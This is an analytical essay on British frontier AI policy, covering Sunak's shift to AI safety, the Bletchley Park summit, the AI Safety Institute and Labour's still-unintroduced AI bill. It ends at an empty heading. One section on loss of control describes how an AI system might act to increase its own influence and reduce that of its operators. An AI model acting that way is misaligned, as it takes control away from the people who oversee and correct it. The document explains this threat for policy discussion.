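# Frontier AI safety under Rishi Sunak, the 2024 UK election and Labour's promised AI bill

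## Frontier AI, British lawmaking and the people involved

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister of the United Kingdom from October 2022 to July 2024, made the safety of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems a personal priority. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) warned that the technology could help people build chemical or biological weapons, and said he would not put short-term demands ahead of the country's long-term interest. A week later, in November 2023, he hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and founded a government institute to test these systems. But when he called a general election in May 2024, he appealed to voters on security and economic stability, as City AM reported in *Election 2024* (2024), and AI safety barely featured in the Conservative campaign. Labour won after promising binding rules for the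 companies that build the most powerful models, but by early December 2026 its ministers had not brought such a bill to Parliament. This raises two questions: why Sunak did so much about the danger but said so little about it to voters, and why Labour, once in office, was so slow to pass the law it had promised.

### What counts as frontier AI

The systems at issue are known in Britain as frontier AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a short guide to the Bletchley meeting, defines these as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A general-purpose model can draft a letter, write software and answer a chemistry question. AlphaFold falls outside the definition, however well it predicts the shapes of proteins, because it is a narrow system that does only that job. Officials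 did leave room on the summit's agenda for a few narrow systems with dangerous abilities.

The definition refers to "today's" models, so what counts as frontier AI changes over time. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the same summit, gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples, and all three products have since moved to far stronger models. A changing definition is harmless in a speech or a summit agenda but awkward in a law, because a company has to know whether a duty applies to it.

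Developers build such a model in two phases. During pre-training, it processes millions or billions of documents and learns to predict the next word. During fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on selected material to suit it to particular tasks and shape its behaviour. According to the discussion paper, the best models of 2023 cost tens of millions of pounds to develop, and officials expected the cost to reach hundreds of millions or even billions. Few organisations can afford that. Many smaller firms build products on top of the big models, but a British law on frontier AI could apply to only a handful of companies.

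Much of the policy stems from the fact that in 2023 nobody could reliably predict which particular abilities a new model would have. Average performance improves fairly predictably as developers add computing power and data, but users found some abilities only after a model's release. If neither the company nor the government can work out a model's abilities from its design, somebody has to test it, and the political argument is about who does the testing and whether the company may refuse.

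### Misuse, loss of control and present harms

British politicians and commentators used "AI safety" for at least three different worries, often in the same breath.

Misuse means that a person uses a model to cause harm, such as by carrying out a cyber-attack or designing a weapon. The UK government's discussion paper was fairly cautious about biological and chemical risks, noting that experts disagreed about their size, laboratory work remained hard, and no study had yet properly compared the help a model gives with that of an ordinary web search. It was more definite about cyber-attacks, saying that AI had already helped skilled attackers write viruses that change over time to avoid detection, and that criminals were using it to imitate the voices of people their victims trusted. These judgements are about the models of 2023 and don't estimate what current models can do.

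Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The discussion paper described two ways this could happen. People might hand over more and more decisions because AI systems are cheaper or better, until it is too difficult to take those decisions back. Or a system might act to increase its own influence and reduce that of its operators. Many experts thought either outcome very unlikely, but many others thought loss of control was a real possibility and could be permanent and catastrophic. Sunak told his audience that they didn't need to lose sleep over the risk, but that leaders had to take it seriously because so many of the leading developers were themselves warning about it.

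Present harms are those that AI systems already cause. Biased decisions are the usual example. A model trained on records of past hiring or lending can reproduce the prejudice in those records, and deleting race and sex from the data seldom fixes this, because the model can infer both from names and other details. Other examples are deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, recordings or videos) and false information, and many people also include job losses. Officials generally wrote of "societal harms", a term with much the same meaning.

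The debate ran together misuse, loss of control and present harms, understandably, because the first two classify a harm by its cause and the third by its date. A fraudster who clones a voice today is both misusing a model and doing a present harm, and the discussion paper dealt with deepfakes under misuse and biased decisions under societal harms. The government also did not keep to one list. The guide to the summit confined the event's main business to misuse and loss of control, and left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other international bodies and domestic policy. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) named societal harms among the summit's subjects. Sunak gave his new institute a remit that ran from bias to the most extreme risks.

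Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' complaints that the government was focusing on speculative catastrophes at the expense of the harm AI was already doing. The government replied that other processes were dealing with those problems. That reply holds only if those processes make progress, and it doesn't fully answer the complaint, which was about what ministers focus on. The two kinds of harm also need different remedies, so two supporters of "an AI bill" may want very different laws. A job applicant rejected by a biased AI system needs equality law and a regulator willing to enforce it against the employer. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons has to happen at the company that built it, preferably before release.

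### From manifesto to Act

For an incoming government, a policy that needs a law usually starts in the manifesto, the programme a party publishes before a general election. Courts will not enforce a manifesto, but it carries weight in Parliament because, under a custom called the Salisbury convention, the unelected House of Lords does not vote down a government bill that carries out a manifesto promise.

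The next public step is the King's Speech, which the monarch reads at the opening of each session of Parliament. A session usually lasts about a year, though some run much longer. Ministers write the speech to list the laws they plan to introduce. Parliamentary time is short, so departments compete to have their bills included. Ministers can still drop a bill they have announced or introduce one they have not. The exact wording matters because a government that says it will introduce a named bill has made a firmer commitment than one that says it will look for suitable legislation.

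Ministers often also hold a consultation, before or after the King's Speech. The department publishes its proposals, sometimes as a white paper, and companies, campaigners and members of the public reply. Consulting on a technical subject can reveal mistakes while they are still easy to correct, but it can also give ministers an acceptable reason to delay a decision.

A bill is a proposed law. Its first reading is a formality. Members debate its principle at second reading and examine its text in detail in committee. After a report stage and a third reading, the bill goes through the same stages in the other House. Once both Houses agree on the wording, the monarch gives Royal Assent and the bill becomes an Act, though some sections may not take effect until a minister brings them into force. A bill that is unfinished when the session ends lapses unless Parliament agrees to carry it over,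 and every unfinished bill lapses when Parliament dissolves for an election. Labour's promised law on frontier AI had not reached first reading by early December 2026, so members of Parliament had no clauses to debate or amend.

### What ministers can do without a law

A government can do a good deal without passing a new law. Ministers can use money that Parliament has granted to their department to hire people and set up a research unit inside it. Sunak's government had already put £100 million into an AI taskforce when he announced on 26 October 2023 that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate" but to build the capacity to test models within government. The AI Safety Institute was set up within weeks, whereas a bill of any complexity takes months to pass and can take years to prepare.

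The drawback is that a unit of this kind can examine only what a company agrees to show it. It can publish what it finds, but it cannot demand access, impose a fine or stop a release. To do those things, it would need a statutory footing, meaning powers set out in an Act of Parliament.

Prime ministers can rearrange whole departments with similar ease, and can announce the changes in a written statement to Parliament. In a statement of 24 July 2024, recorded in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2024), Sunak's Labour successor, Keir Starmer, noted that one ministry had changed its name a fortnight earlier. He also moved responsibility for relations with the European Union from the Foreign Office to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The following summer, Starmer's *Machinery of Government* (2025) transferred responsibility for public-sector cyber-security to the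 Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), with immediate effect.

DSIT itself shows how quickly a later prime minister can reverse such decisions. Sunak set it up in 2023, and it became the AI Safety Institute's parent department. Labour enlarged it in 2024, as the computing institute BCS recounted in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, by moving the Government Digital Service there from the Cabinet Office. Andy Burnham, who followed Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, abolished it in his first days. Early reports, such as Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026), described a merger with the business department. The official fact sheet, the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, shows something closer to a break-up:

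- AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the institute (by then the AI Security Institute) went to the Cabinet Office.
- Science and innovation went to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).
- Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. The digital service thus had its third home in about two years.

Undoing a reorganisation this way is legally easy but expensive. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, had regarded DSIT as a rare well-planned reorganisation. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports the institute's estimate that a new department costs at least £15 million at the outset, followed by a much larger loss in productivity. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the AI Security Institute, warned that civil servants leave when governments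 reorganise at random, and Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak in preparing the summit, called the decision "a big mistake". Burnham's government replied that technology is not a separate sector and belongs with the departments that deal with industry, culture and public services.

The institute outlasted its parent department, so a body without a statute can survive a change of government. But the institute's survival depended on a decision by ministers. A later Parliament can abolish a statutory body too, though it generally has to pass another law, in public and through both Houses.

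### The 2024 result

Britain elects one member of Parliament for each of 650 constituencies, and the candidate with the most votes wins the seat. On 4 July 2024 Labour won 411 seats with 9,708,716 votes and the Conservatives won 121 with 6,828,372, according to the UK Parliament's *Results for a UK general election on 4 July 2024 Great Britain*. *Election for British House of Commons* (2024), from the electoral research organisation IFES, uses House of Commons Library figures to put Labour's share of the vote across the United Kingdom at 33.7% and the Conservatives' at 23.7% (its Conservative total is 553 votes higher than Parliament's). Full Fact's *The 2024 general election* (2024) explains that some outlets gave Labour 412 seats because they included the Speaker, Lindsay Hoyle, a former Labour member who gave up his party allegiance when he became Speaker.

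The Conservatives, who had won 365 seats in 2019, fell to the lowest total in their history. Labour won more than three-fifths of the seats with a third of the vote, so a lack of seats in the Commons cannot explain the missing AI bill.

### Who held office

Under Sunak and Starmer, the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology (the technology secretary) was responsible for AI policy. Michelle Donelan held the post at the time of the Bletchley summit, Peter Kyle when Labour came in, and Liz Kendall from September 2025. Burnham took office on 20 July 2026, and both Kyle and Kendall left the government, as Eastern Eye reported in *Burnham keeps Mahmood and Nandy as Narayan joins cabinet*. He appointed no successor to Kendall. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* reported that science and innovation had passed to Jonathan Reynolds, the secretary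 of state at BIST.

The AI brief went to Kanishka Narayan, a former civil servant who entered Parliament in 2024 and had been the junior minister for AI and online safety under Starmer. He is now minister of state for artificial intelligence, a joint post in the Cabinet Office and BIST. He attends cabinet but does not head a department.

| Date | Prime minister | Technology secretary | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
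| March 2023 | Rishi Sunak | Michelle Donelan | Government publishes its white paper on AI regulation |
| 26 October 2023 | Sunak | Donelan | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Sunak | Donelan | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| 22 May 2024 | Sunak | Donelan | Sunak calls a general election |
| 4 July 2024 | Sunak | Donelan | Labour wins the election |
| 5 July 2024 | Keir Starmer | Peter Kyle | Labour government takes office |
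| 17 July 2024 | Starmer | Kyle | First King's Speech of the Labour government |
| February 2025 | Starmer | Kyle | Institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| September 2025 | Starmer | Liz Kendall | Kendall succeeds Kyle |
| 20 July 2026 | Andy Burnham | Post abolished | Burnham takes office; Kanishka Narayan, as AI minister, attends cabinet |
| 22 July 2026 | Burnham | None | Government publishes its plan to divide up DSIT and move the institute to the Cabinet Office |
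| Early December 2026 | Burnham | None | Still no frontier AI bill before Parliament |

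## How Sunak's government took up AI safety, March to October 2023

In March 2023 Sunak's ministers wrote about AI mostly as a source of growth and better public services. In a speech in late October at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, Sunak quoted a warning about human extinction. Most of the change came in May and June, but ministers were as reluctant to legislate in October as they had been in March.

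### The white paper of March 2023

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, presented the original policy to Parliament on 29 March in a white paper, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). It set out five principles for developing and using AI. Systems should be safe and secure, they should be suitably open and explainable, they should treat people fairly, somebody should be accountable for them, and people should be able to challenge harmful decisions. Ministers wanted existing regulators, such as the data protection and equality watchdogs, to interpret the principles in their own fields using their current powers, and did not propose a new AI regulator.

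The government proposed to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Donelan pointed out that a chatbot summarising a long article poses very different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice. The white paper gave the example of an imaginary recruitment firm whose software shortlists job applicants and might discriminate against some of them. Under the new framework, the regulators for equality, data protection and employment agencies could issue joint guidance telling the firm what information to provide and how to check for bias.

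None of this would be legally binding at first. Donelan wrote that "initially, we do not intend to introduce new legislation", because acting too early could put undue burdens on business. Ministers expected to add a legal duty when parliamentary time allowed, but they reserved the right to drop it if the voluntary version worked. The duty would have required regulators to take the principles into account, but it would not have directly required anything of the companies building AI.

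This approach suits the recruitment firm, which already has regulators, much better than the developer of a frontier model, because the dangers of a general-purpose model aren't confined to one sector. Ministers partly recognised this problem, noting that only a small number of organisations were developing foundation models (large models, including frontier AI, that others can adapt to many tasks) and that some risks might fall outside every regulator's remit. But they thought it too soon to decide who should be liable for what, and warned that placing too much responsibility on the developers would hamper innovation.

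Extreme risk appeared in the March white paper but was far from the centre of government policy. Officials gave "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" as an example of an unlikely but very serious danger that a central government team should monitor. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future, and artificial general intelligence usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. In the next paragraph, officials wrote that a pro-innovation approach involves tolerating some risk. Their illustrations of the harms AI might do were deepfake pornography, biased lending, dangerous advice from a chatbot, intrusive household devices, disinformation and cyber-attacks.

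### From adoption to safety

On 24 April, Sunak and Donelan announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. They modelled it on the team that had obtained Britain's Covid vaccines, and it reported directly to the two of them. Its original purpose was largely economic. The £100 million was for computing infrastructure and public-service procurement, with the first pilots due within six months, and the aim was to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities. Donelan said the taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability because businesses and the public needed to trust these systems before they would adopt them. Within two months, Sunak had changed the taskforce's focus.

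On 24 May Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory based in London; and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Chloe Smith, then standing in for Donelan as technology secretary, joined them. According to their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges 'Existential' Risk Of AI* called this Sunak's first public acknowledgement of such a threat. His government's white paper had used the word "existential" two months earlier, but only as an example in a passage about procedure.

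The meeting produced no binding commitments. The companies agreed to work with the taskforce, and the group discussed voluntary measures that the laboratories were considering. Sunak met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, two days later, and the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) shows that growth in the technology industry was also on the agenda. The next day, the Daily Mail's *Sunak and Google plot way to keep an eye on AI* (2023) reported that Conservative MPs were pressing Sunak to host an annual summit. It also reported, without naming a source, that he already thought the March white paper was out of date.

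At the end of May, hundreds of AI experts signed a one-sentence public statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Downing Street meeting had come first, so Sunak already knew of the idea, but the statement gave him a text to respond to. On 31 May, The Guardian's *UK should play leading role on global AI guidelines* (2023) quoted him as saying that he wanted people "to be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this", and described him as rapidly shifting his position.

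A week later, on 7 June, Sunak announced that Britain would host an international AI summit in the autumn. He was due to meet President Biden at the White House the next day. The government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited the experts' warning near the top and described the summit's subject as the risks of AI, "including frontier systems", and how countries could reduce them together. In the white paper, the government had promised to make British rules compatible with those of other countries. The summit went further by making the most advanced models a subject of diplomacy and giving officials a deadline of a few months.

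Sunak was less clear about what he wanted from other governments. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Labour MP Darren Jones urged Sunak to offer to host it in Britain. Government sources told The Guardian that a new international organisation wasn't realistic. Yet a week later ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported that Sunak hoped for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. At London Tech Week on 12 June, Sunak said in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, but he didn't say which institution would do the regulating.

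In that speech Sunak also announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. This was the most practical gain of the period, because officials could now hope to examine a model themselves instead of relying on the company's description of it. But the phrase was vague. It could cover priority access to a model already on sale, which is much less useful than a chance to test it before release, and The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share.

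Sunak told the same audience that, with £100 million for the taskforce, Britain was dedicating more money to AI safety than any other government. He and Donelan had announced the same £100 million in April for infrastructure and public services, so the figure is a poor measure of what Britain was spending on safety research that summer and better evidence of how far the taskforce's purpose had moved.

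The change became official on 18 June, when Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. Hogarth had co-written an annual report on progress in AI since 2018. In the UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he described AI safety as short of resources even as the technology accelerated. Safety research before the summit became a key focus of the taskforce. Ministers told the UK Parliament in September that they had renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

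### Sunak's advisers and their critics

The record of who influenced Sunak is uneven, and Matt Clifford's role is the best documented. Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment company that backs new technology businesses, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science. The April announcement named him as adviser to Sunak and Donelan on the taskforce until they found a chair, and he then became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. He later advised Starmer, according to the New Statesman (2026). Hogarth's influence is clearest from June, when he took over a body that reported to the prime minister.

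The company heads had direct access to Sunak in May, and their offer to share models became part of government policy within three weeks. Outside researchers contributed the extinction statement, which Sunak and his officials cited repeatedly. The role of the political staff in 10 Downing Street who worked on AI is harder to trace, because the announcements of April to June do not name them. The joint statement of 24 May also does not show who raised existential threats, or whether anyone at the meeting changed Sunak's mind.

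Critics thought the circle was too small and too close to the industry. The most detailed case came in October in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), an investigation of the taskforce and the people around it by the campaign group The Citizens. The group found that Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in Clifford's company. Paul Christiano, a researcher on the taskforce, had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and Google had given millions of dollars to the institute led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI who was also involved. The Citizens also objected to links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with the movement, had given $1 million to David Krueger, another researcher on the taskforce.

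The Citizens concluded from these ties that large AI companies gain when politicians worry about a distant catastrophe instead of the biased decisions and disinformation their products already cause. It also concluded that donors and researchers who already feared extinction had brought their own priorities into government. The evidence for the ties is fairly specific, but The Citizens phrased many of its charges about the ties' effect as questions, and said it was unclear whether Christiano still had any financial interest in OpenAI. The advisers' shared backgrounds do not show that they gave bad advice, or that Sunak would have chosen differently without them.

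Others besides campaigners against big business made this complaint. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), a polemic in an online magazine with libertarian leanings, claimed that followers of "fringe ideologies", funded by Silicon Valley billionaires, had captured Westminster.

When ministers appointed Hogarth, they said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, and that officials would keep checking for new conflicts of interest. The Citizens replied that the same standard should apply to everyone on the taskforce. That is a reasonable point, since the published arrangement covered only its chair.

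The appointments also have a practical defence. In the Royal Society speech, Sunak said that the only people testing AI for safety were the organisations developing it, and that government should not leave them "marking their own homework". To test the largest models itself, the government needed people who understood them, and in 2023 few such people were independent of both the companies and the donors who funded safety research. This is a good argument for hiring Christiano to test models, but a weaker one for letting the same small group decide which risks a summit should discuss, because a specialist in discrimination law would have had as much to contribute to that decision.

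The criticism revived in 2026, when Clifford joined Anthropic, where Sunak already had a role. In *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, an openDemocracy opinion piece, the campaigner Tom Darling called for a statutory cooling-off period for people who move from making policy to the companies it affects. Clifford at first planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, then said he would leave after six months so that his new job would not become a distraction. His move strengthens the case for rules on such jobs, but it is weak evidence about the advice he gave three years earlier.

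### The Royal Society speech

Sunak gave his fullest account of the danger in a speech on 26 October 2023, six days before the summit opened. The same day he published the government's analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies, which he called a highly unusual step. In the speech he discussed weapons, terrorism and crime, then loss of control, which he placed among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and associated with "super intelligence", AI far more capable than people. He then quoted the extinction statement from May.

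Sunak did not describe how people might lose control of AI or give a probability. He acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen, but argued that leaders should prepare anyway because the consequences would be so serious. Governments reason this way about pandemics and nuclear accidents. His argument is weakest where it relies on the developers' own warnings, because anyone who suspects the companies of exaggerating for commercial reasons will give those warnings little weight.

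Lionel Tarassenko, an engineering professor, raised a different objection in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023). He said that extrapolation is so inexact that its results are often no better than random, and he doubted that there was much to gain from thinking so far ahead. This is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of superintelligence, but it applies much less to Sunak, who had not made one and mainly proposed finding out what existing and forthcoming models could do.

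Sunak then turned to regulation. He said that companies had an incentive to compete to build the best models fastest and did not always understand what those models could become capable of, and that only governments could properly assess threats to national security. Still, he gave two reasons for waiting to legislate. Britain should have a presumption in favour of innovation, as "a point of principle", and nobody could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". Answering questions afterwards, he added that encouraging innovation had historically been the right approach for Britain, as City AM's *Rishi Sunak* reported. He wanted the government to build its own expertise first, through what became the AI Safety Institute.

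Limited understanding of AI is a strong argument against some laws. If Parliament had set detailed technical standards for models in 2023, it would probably have had to rewrite them soon afterwards. But Parliament does not need to know what a new model can do to require the company to tell the government about it and let officials test it. If anything, not knowing is a reason to want such a law. Sunak's speech did not address this option. He relied on the "privileged access" that companies had already granted, so the companies he did not trust to assess their own models could still decide whether to let officials test them.

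The CBI (2023), Britain's main business lobby, welcomed Sunak's promise not to rush to regulate AI, but wanted equal energy put into the technology's immediate governance and adoption. The Institute of Economic Affairs (2023), a free-market think tank, accepted in *AI overregulation risks human progress* that specific problems would need safety measures but complained of "fear mongering". In the Spectator article *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, Heale (2023) suggested that the nickname "Dr Doom" suited Sunak at certain points in the speech.

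### Why Sunak took up the issue

Investment is the best-documented motive. Sunak and his officials openly presented safety and investment as parts of the same plan. At London Tech Week, Sunak linked AI to economic growth, one of his five priorities as prime minister, and said that leading on AI "also means leading on AI safety". At the Royal Society he argued that a reputation for safe AI would attract jobs and investment. The announcement of the summit listed new London offices for OpenAI and Anthropic, and a new European headquarters for AI development for Palantir, an American data company.

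Ministers also openly linked their AI policy to Brexit, but more narrowly than the usual claim that Sunak was looking for a post-Brexit role for Britain. Donelan wrote in March that leaving the European Union had freed the country to design its own approach, and in June officials said it allowed Britain to act more quickly. Sunak certainly wanted international influence. Verdict (2023) reported that when reporters in Washington asked him why the United States should listen to a mid-sized country, he answered that Britain was a global leader in AI. But the claim that he chose AI safety to make up for influence lost through Brexit is an inference.

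The claim that Sunak was motivated by his personal legacy is also an inference. On the day of the Royal Society speech, Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government, suggested that Sunak might have seen global leadership on AI as his best chance of being remembered, and perhaps as a welcome distraction from problems at home. This fits the circumstances, since Sunak was well behind in the polls, might have had less than a year left in office, and was convening other countries before Britain had settled its own rules. But a prime minister who believed that AI was advancing dangerously fast would also have been in a hurry, so the timing is consistent with both explanations.

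Gill thought that people should also take Sunak at his word, particularly since the summit was unlikely to win votes. That is a fair reason to believe his concern was real, though a politician who wants a place in history may also accept a policy that wins no votes. Sunak was enthusiastic about AI before he spoke publicly about its dangers. He had doubled the number of AI scholarships as chancellor, and his statements about extreme risk date from May 2023, when the company heads and then the researchers were raising it with governments.

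Most plausibly, Sunak believed in the technology, came to take its extreme risks seriously, and saw advantages for Britain and for himself in doing so. His concern can explain why he spent so much of his limited time on the subject, but not why he preferred a summit and a testing unit to a law. His belief that light regulation attracts investment explains that preference, and he held that belief before he first spoke publicly about extinction.

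## The Bletchley Park summit and the AI Safety Institute

Within a week of the Royal Society speech, Sunak had the international summit and the permanent government unit for testing AI models that he preferred to a law. The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the Second World War codebreaking centre north of London. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed on a description of the danger, and a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on a plan to test the next generation of models. Neither agreement placed a legal duty on companies. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) on the second day of the summit.

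### Two days at Bletchley Park

About 150 people from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society groups took part, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They included Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, and António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations. Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis of Google DeepMind also attended, as did Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, whose new company xAI was building its own large models.

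On the first day, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, welcomed delegates to what she called the first global summit on frontier AI safety, and King Charles sent a video message (Donelan, *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*). Delegates then met in roundtables to discuss the risks and what governments, companies and researchers should each do about them. Sunak joined on the second day, which was less open and centred on meetings among what British officials called a small group of countries "with shared values" (Kinnard 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, Associated Press). The heads of the AI companies and a few civil society leaders also took part.

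The organisers limited the summit to frontier AI, and mostly to misuse and loss of control, mainly because they thought those risks were urgent. Companies expected to release considerably more powerful models in 2024, and the summary describes a "narrow window" for governments to act. The organisers had left other harms to other bodies, including the Council of Europe, which was negotiating a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, and the G7 group of rich democracies, which had a project that covered disinformation and elections. The narrow agenda probably also made agreement easier, though officials did not give that as a reason. The United States and China would have found it much harder to agree on a text about surveillance or political speech than on one about biological weapons.

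### The invitation to China

Some in Sunak's party thought he should not have invited China. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him shortly before the summit asking him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing, unlike the West, saw AI as a means of state control.

After China signed the summit's declaration, Sunak (2023) replied to his critics in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. He said some had argued that Britain shouldn't invite China and others that it could never get an agreement with China, and that "both were wrong". He also said a serious strategy for AI safety had to begin by engaging all the leading AI powers.

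China's signature proves less than Sunak claimed. It disproves the prediction that Beijing would never agree to a text, but Truss objected to China's presence whatever it might sign. The declaration also committed its signatories to so little that China gave up almost nothing. Sunak's strategic argument is better. If people could lose control of an AI system, it matters little which country built it, and an agreement without China would not address a large part of that danger. The argument is weaker for misuse, because a government that fears cyber-attacks by other states has good reason not to share with them what it learns from testing.

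The summit's format partly met both concerns. China signed the general statement on the first day but did not attend the second, when governments and companies discussed testing models for threats to national security. Musk called China's involvement "essential", and Gill judged in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that Sunak had withstood the controversy.

### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The signatories were especially concerned about cyber-security and biotechnology, and that frontier AI could amplify disinformation. They thought the risks arose partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do. The declaration described loss of control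 as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want. It did not use the words "extinction" or "existential", although Sunak had quoted the researchers' extinction warning six days earlier.

The signatories agreed to identify the risks that concerned them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them. Each would develop its own policies in proportion to those risks, cooperating "as appropriate". They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024, which was the only commitment with a date.

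The declaration created no regulator or inspection system and set no threshold for when a model would be too dangerous to release. It assigned a "particularly strong responsibility" to the developers of unusually powerful systems, but only encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous abilities. It did not mention military AI or job losses. Each country remained free to decide how much to regulate, and the text specifically allowed for a "pro-innovation" approach, the phrase in the title of Donelan's white paper.

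Sunak called the Bletchley Declaration the first international statement on the nature of the risks from frontier AI. Its main value is that governments as different as those of the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil accepted in writing that catastrophic harm was possible. A stricter text would probably have had fewer signatures.

Accounts differ on the number of signatories. The declaration lists 28 countries and the European Union, 29 in total. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), issued on the day, refers first to 28 countries "including the US, EU and China" and then to 28 countries "as well as the EU". The second version is correct. A note at the end of the declaration probably added to the confusion, since it defines "countries" to include international organisations.

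Other totals depend on who is counted. LBC's *We owe it to our children to grip AI risks ‘early enough’* (2023) reported that Sunak was hosting representatives of 27 countries, which is right if it leaves out Britain. In a 2025 letter to a parliamentary committee, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology referred to "30 nations" at Bletchley. The list reaches 30 only if it includes both the European Union and New Zealand, which was not among the countries at the summit and joined in October 2024.

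### The agreement on testing

The most practical result came on the second afternoon. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that governments and companies agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models. The governments were those of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Union. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. A later UK government progress report on AISI gives the number of companies as nine rather than ten, presumably because Google owns Google DeepMind.

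The tests were to cover national security, public safety and harms to society, and to take place before and after a company released a model to users. Testing before release matters because the developer can still delay the launch or strengthen the safeguards. Mistakes are much harder to undo after release, especially if the company has published the model for anyone to download.

But the participants did not say how long testers would have with a model before its release, so a company could hand one over two days before launch and still claim to have kept its word. They also did not specify which models counted as the next generation, or whether testers would see them with their safeguards removed, which can reveal abilities that an ordinary user would not find. They did not say what would happen if testers found something dangerous or had not finished by the launch date.

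Responsibility for the tests was defined just as loosely. Governments recognised a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluated models "developed within their countries". They would share the results, where they safely could, with other countries where the model was going on sale. Most of the leading developers were American, so Britain's access to their models would depend on the companies' goodwill and on cooperation with the US government. The participants added that countries where companies deployed a model remained responsible for protecting their own citizens.

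None of this had legal force, because the document is a chair's statement, Britain's record of what the participants had agreed, rather than a treaty or contract. Under it, governments would "plan to" collaborate, and would invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement issued a week later, said the companies had agreed to "support" appropriate independent testing of their next models. Sunak called the deal a "landmark agreement", but he had no means of enforcing it, and within months there were doubts about whether the companies were keeping to it.

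The chair's summary, written by Sunak's government, records that multiple participants at Bletchley suggested voluntary commitments would in due course need a legal or regulatory footing. Some proposed that governments should in certain circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer had shown it to be safe, or that testing should begin while a model was still in training. Others wanted standards for how often a system could fail, or an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The participants agreed to return to these ideas at later summits.

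Just before the summit, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also published their AI safety policies at the government's request. Outsiders could then compare the companies' later conduct with these policies. Mistral and xAI, which joined the testing plan, are not listed among the companies that published policies.

### The scientific report

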